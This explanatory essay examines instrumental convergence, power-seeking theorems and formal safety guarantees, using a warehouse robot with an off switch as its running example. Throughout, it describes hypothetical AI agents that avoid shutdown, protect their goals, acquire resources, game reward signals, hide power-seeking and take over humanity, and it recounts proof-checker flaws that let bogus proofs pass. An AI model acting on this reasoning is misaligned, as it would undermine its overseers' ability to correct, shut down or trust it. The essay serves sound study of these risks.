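# Instrumental convergence and the limits of formal safety guarantees

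## Agents, goals and what a formal guarantee is

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping control over what happens next. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the hypothesis its standard wording in 2012. If it is right, a capable AI system could harm people without intending to. One proposed remedy is a formal safety guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that a system has some stated property. Its advocates want such a proof because it can cover every case, while tests can only sample what a system does.

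### Final and instrumental goals

A woman who runs every morning tells a friend that she does it to stay healthy. If the friend asks what is good about health, she may name some further thing, or she may reply that health is simply worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* uses chains of questions like this one to show that if one thing is good only because of another, and that one only because of a third, something at the end of the chain must be good in its own right.

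A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it pursues because it helps to achieve something else. For someone who runs to stay healthy, health is the final goal and running is instrumental. If running ruins her knees, she can take up swimming instead and lose nothing she cared about. *Intrinsic values*, a page from the University of Hong Kong, points out that the same thing can be both kinds of goal. Many people run for their health and also love running.

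In instrumental convergence, a final goal is whatever an agent in fact pursues for its own sake, even if it is wicked or pointless. Philosophers mostly ask a different question, which is what really is good for its own sake. Goals converge when agents with different final goals need the same thing first. For example, people saving for a house, a voyage or a gift to charity have final goals with little in common, but they all need money.

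### Maximising expected utility

Most means are less certain than a morning run, and decision theory describes how an agent should choose among them. Its usual rule is to maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the rule with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. The walker gives each outcome a number, its utility, which measures how much she prefers it: 10 for staying dry with her hands free, 5 for staying dry but carrying an umbrella, 0 for getting wet. The expected utility of an act A is a sum over the possible outcomes o, in which each outcome's utility counts in proportion to its probability given the act:

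EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0, she would still rank the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would yield 4.4 and taking it would yield 4, so she should leave it. A utility function therefore has to record how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, not just how it ranks them.

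In this vocabulary, final goals attach to outcomes, and acts are instrumental. The walker cares about umbrellas only because of the weather. Utility need not be selfish. Most decision theorists now treat it as a measure of preference rather than pleasure, so a machine could have a utility function without having feelings.

Expected utility is the prevailing theory of how an agent ought to choose means to its ends. People often choose otherwise, and AI systems may too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four challenges to expected utility: infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't readily be compared, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

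### A decision process with an off switch

The umbrella example involves a single decision. An agent that acts over time makes a series of decisions, each of which changes what it can do next. The standard model of this is the *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

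A hypothetical warehouse robot starts in a hall with an off switch on the wall. It receives a reward of 2 for every minute in the depot, where the work is, and 1 for every minute it is off, because that saves electricity.

| State | Reward per step | What the actions do |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | "Walk" leads to Corridor; "press" leads to Off |
| Corridor | 0 | "Walk" leads to Depot |
| Depot | 2 | "Walk" leads back to Corridor |
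| Off | 1 | Every action leads back to Off |

Any other action leaves the robot where it is. Off is a *terminal state*, meaning that the robot cannot leave it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses such states to model an agent's shutdown or destruction.

A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state. The *discount factor*, for which the usual symbol is γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts against a reward now. The value of a policy is the sum of the rewards that it collects, each shrunk by γ once for every step of delay:

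V = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

When chance affects the outcome, the value is the average of that sum. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

Only two policies matter for a robot in the hall. If it presses the switch immediately, it collects γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). If it walks to the depot and stays there, it collects nothing for two steps and 2 at every step afterwards, for a discounted total of 2γ²/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, the switch is worth 9 and the depot 16.2, so the optimal robot walks past the switch. With γ at 0.4, the switch is worth about 0.67 and the depot about 0.53, so the optimal robot turns itself off. The two policies tie when γ is 0.5.

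The robot gets no reward for surviving, and it even earns something for being off. The far-sighted robot avoids the switch only because shutdown would keep it from reaching the depot, and it enters the corridor, which earns nothing, only to get to the depot. Avoiding the switch and entering the corridor are therefore instrumental goals. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as their formal stand-in for highly intelligent agents. This is an idealisation, and they leave it to later work to extend their results to the policies that real systems learn.

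### The three parts of a guarantee

Suppose the robot's owner wants an assurance that it will turn itself off. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research programme for AI systems with proofs attached, and divides such an assurance into three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of the environment and of how the system's actions affect it, which here is the table. The *specification* is a precise statement of the desired property, here "the robot is in the state Off from the first step onward". The *verifier* supplies a checkable argument that the system meets the specification in the world model. For the robot, that argument is the comparison of two sums, which shows that every optimal policy presses the switch if γ is between 0 and one half.

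The owner then has a conditional guarantee. If the warehouse matches the table and the robot follows an optimal policy with a γ in that range, the robot will turn itself off. The proof gives her no evidence that either condition holds. Suppose a minute in the depot actually earns 3. The break-even point then falls from one half to one third, and a robot with a γ of 0.4 walks to the depot instead of turning itself off. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the warehouse is false.

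For real systems, the verifier is usually a computer program. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

### When an assumption fails

In the warehouse the false assumption is easy to see. A program of about a dozen lines shows how well one can hide. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating the procedure on the rest. If "low" and "high" are the first and last positions still in play, this line finds the middle:

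`mid = (low + high) / 2`

The computer scientist Jon Bentley proved a binary search program correct in his book *Programming Pearls*, and then tested it. Two decades later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that it still contained a bug. The version Bloch had written for Java's standard library had the same bug, which remained there for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

In mathematics, the line gives the midpoint of any two whole numbers, but an ordinary Java integer cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.2 billion and high is 1.8 billion, the midpoint is 1.5 billion, but the sum is 3 billion, which is too large to store. The machine wraps the sum round to −1,294,967,296, halves that, looks for entry number −647,483,648, and stops with an error. Lists that long were inconceivable in the 1980s, so nobody had reason to notice the assumption that sums stay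 in range. The program still works on short lists, but the proof gives no reason to expect it to work on very long ones, because one of its premises is false for them. Bloch advises both proving and testing programs, and relying on neither to remove every bug.

Careful engineers write down their assumptions. seL4 is an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists, among other things, that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct on one family of processors, that about 1,200 lines of start-up code have worked correctly, and that the hardware works as modelled and nobody has tampered with it. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the model, and the developers know that the model omits leaks through timing. The list is useful because a reviewer can examine a few plain statements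 instead of thousands of lines of code. But a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory still defeats the proof, and the developers conclude that no proof gives an absolute guarantee about the physical world.

A proof can guarantee a great deal within its bounds. Lean (2026) reports that an AI rewrote zlib, a compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing the compressed data always returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing that program with more than 105 million automated runs. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they exposed a crash in the unverified code that reads archive files and a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software on which every Lean program depends.

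A formal guarantee also assumes that the verifier is correct. A fault in the verifier can be worse than one elsewhere because it can let the verifier accept a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Suppose someone has proved both P and not-P. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true for any Q. Since P is also false, Q must be true. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates this with a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. When Lean cut a one-byte slice from a text at an extremely distant position, its logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled code gave the whole text. The researchers combined these results to show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, then used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's theorem in a few lines.

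That trick relied on an optional axiom that requires users to trust the compiler, and anyone who lists the proof's axioms will see it. Faults in the kernel are more serious. In July 2026 the Lean developers fixed two that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted. According to Lean (2026), a researcher working with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found one of them, and the other worked even against the tool that the developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs.

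### Cannot, does not, has no incentive to

Even when a proof is sound and its assumptions are true, the result may be weaker than it sounds, because there are different kinds of specification. Let X be the robot's walk into the corridor, which lets it escape the switch.

To say that the robot *cannot* do X is to make a claim about the world model. If the owner bricks up the corridor, no policy can get the robot to the depot, whatever the rewards are. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Such a proof is attractive because it requires no knowledge of an agent's goals, but it does require a world model that includes every route to X.

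The claim that the robot *does not* do X is about one policy. The corridor is open, but this robot's policy is to press the switch. Engineers prove claims of this kind about controllers for drones and other machines, for instance that a controller keeps the machine within a safe region. The proof no longer applies if someone changes the policy by retraining the system.

The robot *has no incentive* to do X if no policy that includes X has a higher value than the best policy without it. Whether this is true depends on the robot's rewards and its discount factor, γ. It is true when γ is 0.4 but false when γ is 0.9. Some researchers have looked for designs in which an AI has no incentive to influence the outside world, or even to learn about it.

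Within one world model, an agent that cannot do something does not do it, but an agent with no incentive to do something may still be able to do it, and may do it. When γ is exactly one half, the robot neither gains nor loses by walking to the depot, so it may well go. A clumsy robot may go by mistake. A robot with every incentive to reach the depot may also stay in the hall because it plans too badly to find the way, but a guarantee that relies on bad planning no longer holds when the planning improves.

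### Certain and probabilistic guarantees

A guarantee that holds with certainty covers every case that the world model allows. A probabilistic guarantee puts an upper limit on the chance that the system violates its specification. Dalrymple and colleagues accept both, along with weaker estimates that approach a true limit as the verifier uses more computation. Probabilistic guarantees require additional assumptions. If two sensors each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 times, and their failures are independent, both miss it once in a million times. If fog can blind both at once, their failures are not independent and the one-in-a-million figure no longer holds.

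A proof that a policy is certain to meet its specification in a world model also gives only a probability that it will do so in reality. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A policy with a flawless proof will then meet its specification in reality over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000. The true probability may be far higher, but the proof does not establish that.

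### Agents more capable than their makers

Unlike a search routine or an operating-system kernel, a sufficiently advanced AI might outwit the people who verify it. The case for using proofs with such a system starts from the fact that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking, so people need not understand the system or its proof. Machines already produce proofs so long that no one will read them. Trail of Bits mentions a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from the AI company Anthropic.

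People have to supply the world model, the definition of harm and the list of assumptions that a proof checker uses. An agent that plans better than its makers may also be better at finding a case they left out, such as a window beside a bricked-up corridor. It is unclear whether a proof could cover such an agent.

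## The instrumental convergence thesis, step by step

Proving that a capable agent is safe requires knowing which behaviour to rule out. The instrumental convergence thesis is an attempt to predict some of that behaviour without knowing the agent's final goal.

### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. His "drives" are tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have unless their makers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro expects such systems to:

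- model their own workings and improve themselves
- work out what their goals are and express them as a utility function
- act more and more like the rational agents of economics
- protect the utility function from change, and their measure of success from corruption
- protect themselves
- acquire resources and use them efficiently

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute conference talk, illustrates the drives with a chess robot. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so it will try to stop anyone from unplugging it. More computing power would help it play, so it will try to break into other machines. A better algorithm would permanently improve its play, but a botched upgrade that altered its goals would do equally lasting damage, so it will study itself carefully before changing anything.

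A subtler problem is that the robot may corrupt its own measure of success. A register in the robot counts the games it has won. The robot can raise this number directly instead of playing chess, but doing so increases its utility only if its utility function rewards a high number in the register rather than actual wins.

Omohundro expects self-improving AIs to behave rationally because irrational agents waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel and ending up no better off by her own standards. A theorem of economics shows that agents are safe from such losses if and only if they act as if they maximise expected utility. Competitors exploit only the weaknesses they have found, but a self-improving AI would look for all of its own and remove those it could fix without taking too many resources.

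### Bostrom's five goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) keeps the idea but drops the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. Most people have no urge to file a tax return, but they file one to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want. Bostrom's thesis is that attaining certain things, of which he names five, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

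The first instrumental goal is self-preservation. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, even if it places no value on its own existence.

The second is goal preservation, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to keep wanting them, because it will stop making them if it doesn't. For software agents, Bostrom thinks this matters more than survival, since a copy with the same goals can carry on the work. He allows several exceptions. If others can read an agent's goals, it may win their trust by adopting a new final goal of keeping its promises. It may also drop part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of storage and will probably never matter.

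Cognitive enhancement helps because better reasoning leads to better decisions. But thinking uses resources, and an agent with good advisers may not need to do much of it. A sea squirt larva digests part of its brain after it has permanently attached itself to a rock and no longer needs to swim.

Better technology lets an agent get more of what it values from the same inputs. Whether an invention is better depends on whose goals are at stake. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms, for example, may have judged their own interests correctly.

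The last goal is acquiring resources. People accumulate wealth largely for status, but Bostrom argues that even a machine with no rivals would have reason to gather more than a modest amount, because spare matter and energy can become backups, defences or faster computers, all of which help with almost any project. Once an agent can build a self-copying probe, it can gather the resources of other star systems by launching just one. Agents without such technology, or with equally powerful competitors, may not find expansion worthwhile. The prediction of unlimited acquisition therefore applies mainly to a *singleton*, an agent so far ahead that nobody can effectively oppose it.

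### Orthogonality and paperclips

Bostrom pairs this claim about means with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A superintelligence, which far exceeds every human in that skill, could in principle have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on an island or maximising the number of paperclips. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible and does not imply that all goals are equally likely or easy to install.

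Orthogonality means we cannot assume that a very intelligent machine will be kind or wise, and convergence means we cannot assume that it will leave us alone if its goal is silly. A paperclip maximiser could harm people without being hostile to them, because they might interfere with it and their bodies and cities contain material it could use. While it is weak, cooperating with people may be the best way to get paperclips made. If it later expects to get more paperclips by destroying people, it will change its behaviour at once, so its earlier cooperation is poor evidence of what it will do.

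The mathematician Olle Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined both theses for weaknesses. One challenge comes from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover those truths and be moved by them to act well, then great intelligence would not be compatible with every goal. Bostrom answers that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully. Häggström also considers goals that refer to themselves. Omohundro had already described an agent that wants its stored utility function to have the value zero. It must rewrite that function to succeed, so it has no reason to preserve it. Hardly anyone would build such an agent, but it shows that goal preservation has exceptions. Häggström judges the criticisms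 "far from conclusive", though he thinks they make the theory's predictions tentative.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" ambiguously, to mean both instrumental intelligence, which serves given goals, and general intelligence. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument still holds once the concepts are clear. Being able to reflect on a goal does not by itself give an agent a reason to abandon it. A paperclip maximiser could consider every human objection to paperclips and find none relevant to how many it will make.

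### One thesis, three claims

Bostrom infers what an agent will probably do from what would help it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims and adds a third that the argument for catastrophe requires. He uses himself as a test case, noting that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it.

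| Claim | Content | The person who values money |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Some means would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations | True: money helps with most of what he wants |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue those means | True of a salary, but not of a robbery |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They will probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | False: he has no wish to rule the world |

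Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Realization because agents have more than one goal. The robbery would bring in money, but it would also harm other people and break the law, and Thorstad wants to avoid both. Even an agent that pursues money or power may stop well short of taking everything.

The example shows that the later claims do not follow from the first. It is less reassuring about AI, because Thorstad's restraint comes entirely from his other values. He might assign the money a utility of 10 and the harm to others a utility of −100, so he stays at home. An agent that assigned the harm a utility of zero would rob the bank. A paperclip maximiser has no second goal to weigh against making paperclips. Whether AI systems will resemble Thorstad or the paperclip maximiser depends on which goals they have and how heavily they weigh them.

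### How much is enough?

Even the first claim is open to dispute when the means is an extreme quantity of resources. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, starts by asking what it is for an action to promote a goal. The obvious answer is that the action makes success more likely, but more likely than what? If the comparison is with doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, although a job applicant may have a case where leaving the hiring committee alone is the only way to get the job. Sharadin concludes that promotion always involves a comparison between two actions. Doing A rather than B promotes goal G when

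P(G | A) > P(G | B)

This makes some alarming claims harmless. A man named Brett is more likely to achieve almost any goal by eating people than by eating poison, but that is a reason to avoid him only if he has nothing else to eat. Similarly, extreme resources would help with almost any goal more than no resources would, but an agent can usually acquire a moderate amount instead. The dangerous claim is that extreme resources are better than moderate ones for almost any goal, which Sharadin thinks is false. A dollar buys a stick of gum as surely as a million dollars does, and a million dollars would be a setback for someone whose goal is to be middle class.

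Bostrom had anticipated part of this with an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can never be certain that it counted correctly. Suppose it is 99.9% confident, and more equipment would let it run a check that raised its chance of success to 99.99%. If getting the equipment has no downside and the agent has no better option, it should get the equipment, run the check, and then look for another check, so even a limited goal can give an agent reason to keep acquiring resources without limit.

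This works only while acquiring resources takes almost no effort and carries almost no risk. If seizing the equipment carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of ruining the paperclips, the expected gain would vanish and the agent should stop. Sharadin makes a similar point about open-ended goals, such as calculating ever more digits of pi. He would happily have millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them, because the pursuit is difficult and can go badly wrong. Bostrom would reply that these difficulties and risks shrink as an agent's technology improves and its rivals fall behind. On that view, Sharadin's objection applies most to agents of moderate ability and least to a singleton.

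A defender can also question whether the gum buyer matters, since nobody would build a superintelligence to buy gum. As Thorstad describes the debate, defenders argue that it is hard to find *useful* goals for which power would not be valuable. Sharadin grants, at least for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence with an open-ended goal could be frightening. But anyone who relies on that has to show that AI systems are likely to have such goals, whereas Bostrom's argument was supposed to work without knowing their goals. Dmitri Gallow's formal work supports the same conclusion, and Turner and colleagues use their theorems to try to show that at least keeping one's options open serves most goals.

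### Would an agent pursue the means?

Even if resources and survival would help an agent achieve its goals, it will pursue them only if it chooses its actions by what serves those goals. Omohundro argues that advanced systems will come to choose this way because they need to avoid exploitation. The philosopher Adam Bales examines this step in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), which Thorstad cites to support the doubt that AI systems are well described as having goals and optimising for them.

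Bostrom himself gives a reason to think the pressure from exploitation is limited. A clever bookmaker can drain money from someone whose beliefs violate the laws of probability, but someone who never expects to meet the bookmaker loses little by keeping those beliefs, and correcting them takes effort. The better defence of the convergence thesis is that it does not require a perfect maximiser. A chess robot with muddled preferences may still plan well enough to take into account that it cannot play while unplugged. Bales's doubt then counts against the claim that every advanced AI will become a maximiser, and against predictions that depend on one, but not against a narrower claim about systems that do plan towards goals.

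Human behavior is mixed evidence for a drive to self-improve. Omohundro supports his claim that AI systems will have this drive by pointing to an $8 billion human self-improvement industry. *AI prediction case study 5* replies that people who don't want to improve themselves must then count as evidence against the claim. Some reject high-powered careers, and the Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit made people fitter to serve Satan. A defender has to hold either that AI systems will differ from many humans in wanting to improve themselves, or that those humans would change if they became superintelligent.

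In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. On their view, it requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, so it is not irrational for the agent to stop pursuing it.

A critic in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* tests the timing argument with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints on the first day, doesn't press the button, and on the second day no longer cares about the wall. According to the timing argument, she was never irrational. The critic answers that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still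 wanted the wall blue and knew that pressing the button was necessary.

Much depends on how an agent scores the future. Let sₜ be the state of the world at time t, and Vₜ the agent's way of valuing states at that time. Another participant in the discussion compares two agents, which maximise the expected values of these sums:

V₀(s₀) + V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …

V₀(s₀) + V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …

The first agent judges every future state by its present goal, so it will resist any change that would lead it to act against that goal. The second judges each state by whatever goal it will have by then, so it has no reason to protect its present goal and has a reason to replace it with one that is trivially easy to satisfy. Southan replies that he and his co-authors predict neither kind of change; they claim only that abandoning a goal is not instrumentally irrational. He also finds it plausible that people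 will build agents of the first kind. Such agents would preserve their goals, but that prediction would rest on how people built them rather than on rationality alone.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe why an AI might choose to alter its utility function where others can see it. Doing so might make its promises and threats more credible, or make it harder to blackmail. They see a conflict with orthogonality, since the agent's intelligence would then influence its goals. Much of this is compatible with Bostrom's account. He had already listed such bargaining among the exceptions to goal preservation, and had noted that some combinations of intelligence and goal may be unstable in minds able to modify themselves. But these concessions make it harder to predict which goals a powerful agent will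 end up with.

### From seeking power to taking over

The most developed argument for the third claim comes from Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on power-seeking AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2021. In Thorstad's restatement it has six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and pursue goals.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
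3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems, which behave as people intend, than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on those before it, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of the six premises 80% should give about 26% to all of them being true. The convergence thesis supports premises 3 and 4 because, if power helps with most useful goals, it is hard to give a system a useful goal that does not also give it a reason to seek power.

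Defenders then have to explain why systems would end up with bad goals. One reason is *reward misspecification*, in which designers reward something that only stands in for what they want. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomato plants it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines the same mistake on a larger scale, with a superintelligence that must cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours to test its drugs.

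In *goal misgeneralisation*, the agent learns a goal that matches the reward only in training, even if the reward is correct. For example, one agent learned to open chests with keys but came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Such faults can be hard to detect because researchers still struggle to interpret AI systems, and a system that wanted power would have a reason to hide that.

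Thorstad accepts that errors like these happen, but thinks the argument needs much larger ones. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A system might cause a catastrophe if it gave far too little weight to human disempowerment, or valued its own goal so highly that the goal outweighed everything else. Suppose an agent scores each paperclip at 1 and the disempowerment of humanity at −10. It will take over for eleven extra paperclips. An agent that scores disempowerment at minus one billion will also take over if it expects to gain two billion extra paperclips, so a heavy penalty protects people only if the possible gains stay smaller than the penalty.

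Thorstad doubts that language models will go wrong on this scale. Russell's machine is dangerous because it takes a crude instruction literally, whereas language models can infer much of what people leave unsaid. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. It proposed sensible research. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it answered that it would not, because the point was to save lives. It also rejected hoarding keys. Thorstad argues that misgeneralisation becomes rarer and narrower as systems train on more varied material, and that no known case comes close to what the catastrophic claim requires.

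This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will destroy us because it misunderstands a request, but a weaker answer to the fear that it will understand perfectly and not care. A thief, for example, usually knows that stealing is wrong. Bostrom draws on David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, although he does not base the orthogonality thesis on it. A model that cared about people would refuse to infect them, as GPT-4o did, but so would a model that sought power and was sensible enough to hide it, a possibility that Thorstad himself raises.

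Thorstad does not have to prove that AI systems will care about people, since he concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish the catastrophic claim. But a conversation about tumours is not enough to determine what a system would do with real power. Better evidence would come from systems that have something to gain by crossing a limit they understand, and recent experiments on language models are meant to provide it.

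## Theorems that most goals favour keeping options open

Bostrom's thesis is broader than what experiments on particular language models can show, because it covers "a wide range" of final goals, including goals that no system has yet. Turner and colleagues gave that phrase an exact meaning. They proved that in certain Markov decision processes, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. Other researchers have extended the result. Critics accept the mathematics but doubt that we can learn much from it about the systems people will build.

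### Power as an average over goals

Suppose the warehouse has a new floor plan. The robot starts in a hall, where it can press the off switch or walk through a one-way door into the depot. The depot, a workshop and a yard all connect, so the robot can stay in any of these rooms or move to either of the others in one step. If it presses the switch, it stays off. Every state, including Off, yields some reward at each step.

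Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state and represents a final goal. V\*(s, γ) is the largest discounted sum of rewards that any policy can collect from s under R, so it measures how well an agent in s could achieve that goal. R(s) is the reward at the first step, which the formula subtracts because an agent already in s cannot change it. E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions, which represents the range of goals. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. For example, an agent that receives 1 at every step after the first collects a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ), which the factor rescales to 1.

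Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Once the robot is off, it receives Off's reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so the power of Off is 1/2. From the depot, the robot can go straight to the best of three rooms. The largest of three such numbers averages 3/4, so the power of the depot is 3/4. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power. Here, walking seeks more power than pressing the switch.

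These figures depend on the distribution. If the only goal is to be off, Off has a power of 1 and the depot has a power of 0. To claim that the depot has more power for *most* goals, Turner and colleagues need a way to count goals without picking a convenient distribution.

### What "most" means

The theorems rely on counting permutations. Suppose the rewards for Off, the depot, the workshop and the yard are 4, 3, 2 and 1, in some order. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign them. A patient robot goes wherever the 4 is and stays there. The 4 is on Off in 6 permutations, which favour shutdown, and on one of the three rooms in the other 18, which favour staying on. The hall has a reward too, but the robot leaves it at once and never returns, so including it would change the totals but not the one-to-three ratio.

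A claim holds for most reward functions, in this sense, if for any initial set of rewards, at least as many permutations of those rewards support the claim as support its opposite. Turner and colleagues count permutations of whole distributions over reward functions in the same way.

The first theorem is that states with more options have more power. An option here is a record of how often the agent visits each state under some policy, with later visits discounted. From Off, the robot's only option is to remain off. From the depot, it can remain in the depot, which is the same option under a different label, or do other things. If swapping the labels of some states in pairs turns every option at state s′ into an option at state s, then for every discount factor, s has at least as much power as s′ for most distributions.

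The second theorem is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, each of which is the only way into a separate region. If the options in the first region include a relabelled copy of those in the second, then moving to the first region is optimal for most reward functions, again for every discount factor.

The proof exchanges the rewards of Off and the depot. If a permutation makes pressing the switch strictly better than walking, the exchange always produces one that makes walking strictly better. Different permutations stay different after the exchange, so at least as many permutations favour walking as favour pressing.

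This guarantees only that walking does at least as well as pressing in the count. How much better it does depends on the robot's patience:

| Discount factor γ | Permutations that favour pressing the switch | Permutations that favour walking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 18 |

With a discount factor of 0.1, the robot gives little weight to rewards beyond the next step, so it compares Off with the depot and ignores the other rooms. With a discount factor of 0.9, it will go through a low-reward depot to reach a high-reward yard.

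Turner and colleagues also show that agents that care only about their average reward in the long run tend not to end up in any one particular state if there are others in which they could remain. This result is not specific to shutdown. A robot that could stand still anywhere in a large room will probably not stay forever on one given floor tile, but it may well cross that tile. An agent cannot leave Off, however, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts hunt the player. For most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score, it is optimal for such an agent to avoid dying immediately.

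Turner and colleagues show that the optimal action can lead to a state with less power than an available alternative. The theorems are therefore not true by definition, even though power is the ability to achieve goals and optimal agents achieve theirs. In their counterexample, one state gives access to three possible end states and has a power of 3/4, while another gives access to only two of them and has a power of 2/3. In two cases out of three, the best end state is one of those two, so going through the more powerful state is a detour.

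### From options to resources

Resources and other agents do not appear in any of these theorems. The robot gains power by walking into the depot without anyone else losing power. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. They present this as an extrapolation and say they do not yet formally understand when, or whether, agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) goes further and predicts, without proof, that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

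*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) includes resources in an earlier and quite different model. The model divides the universe into regions. The agent's utility is the sum of what it gets from each region, and it can use resources from one region to act in another. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for a region that replaces whatever resources it uses from elsewhere and produces new ones. Building solar panels is an example, because making them takes energy but they later produce more.

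Benson-Tilsen and Soares first consider a region whose condition doesn't affect the agent's utility. If a cheap lunch there is compatible with an optimal strategy for the other regions, then at least one optimal strategy collects new resources from the region. If those resources also let the agent achieve a better outcome elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy collects new resources from the region.

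A third theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Suppose the agent can achieve a utility of 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 130 with them. If the region's best and worst possible conditions differ by less than 30 in utility to the agent, every optimal strategy still takes resources from the region.

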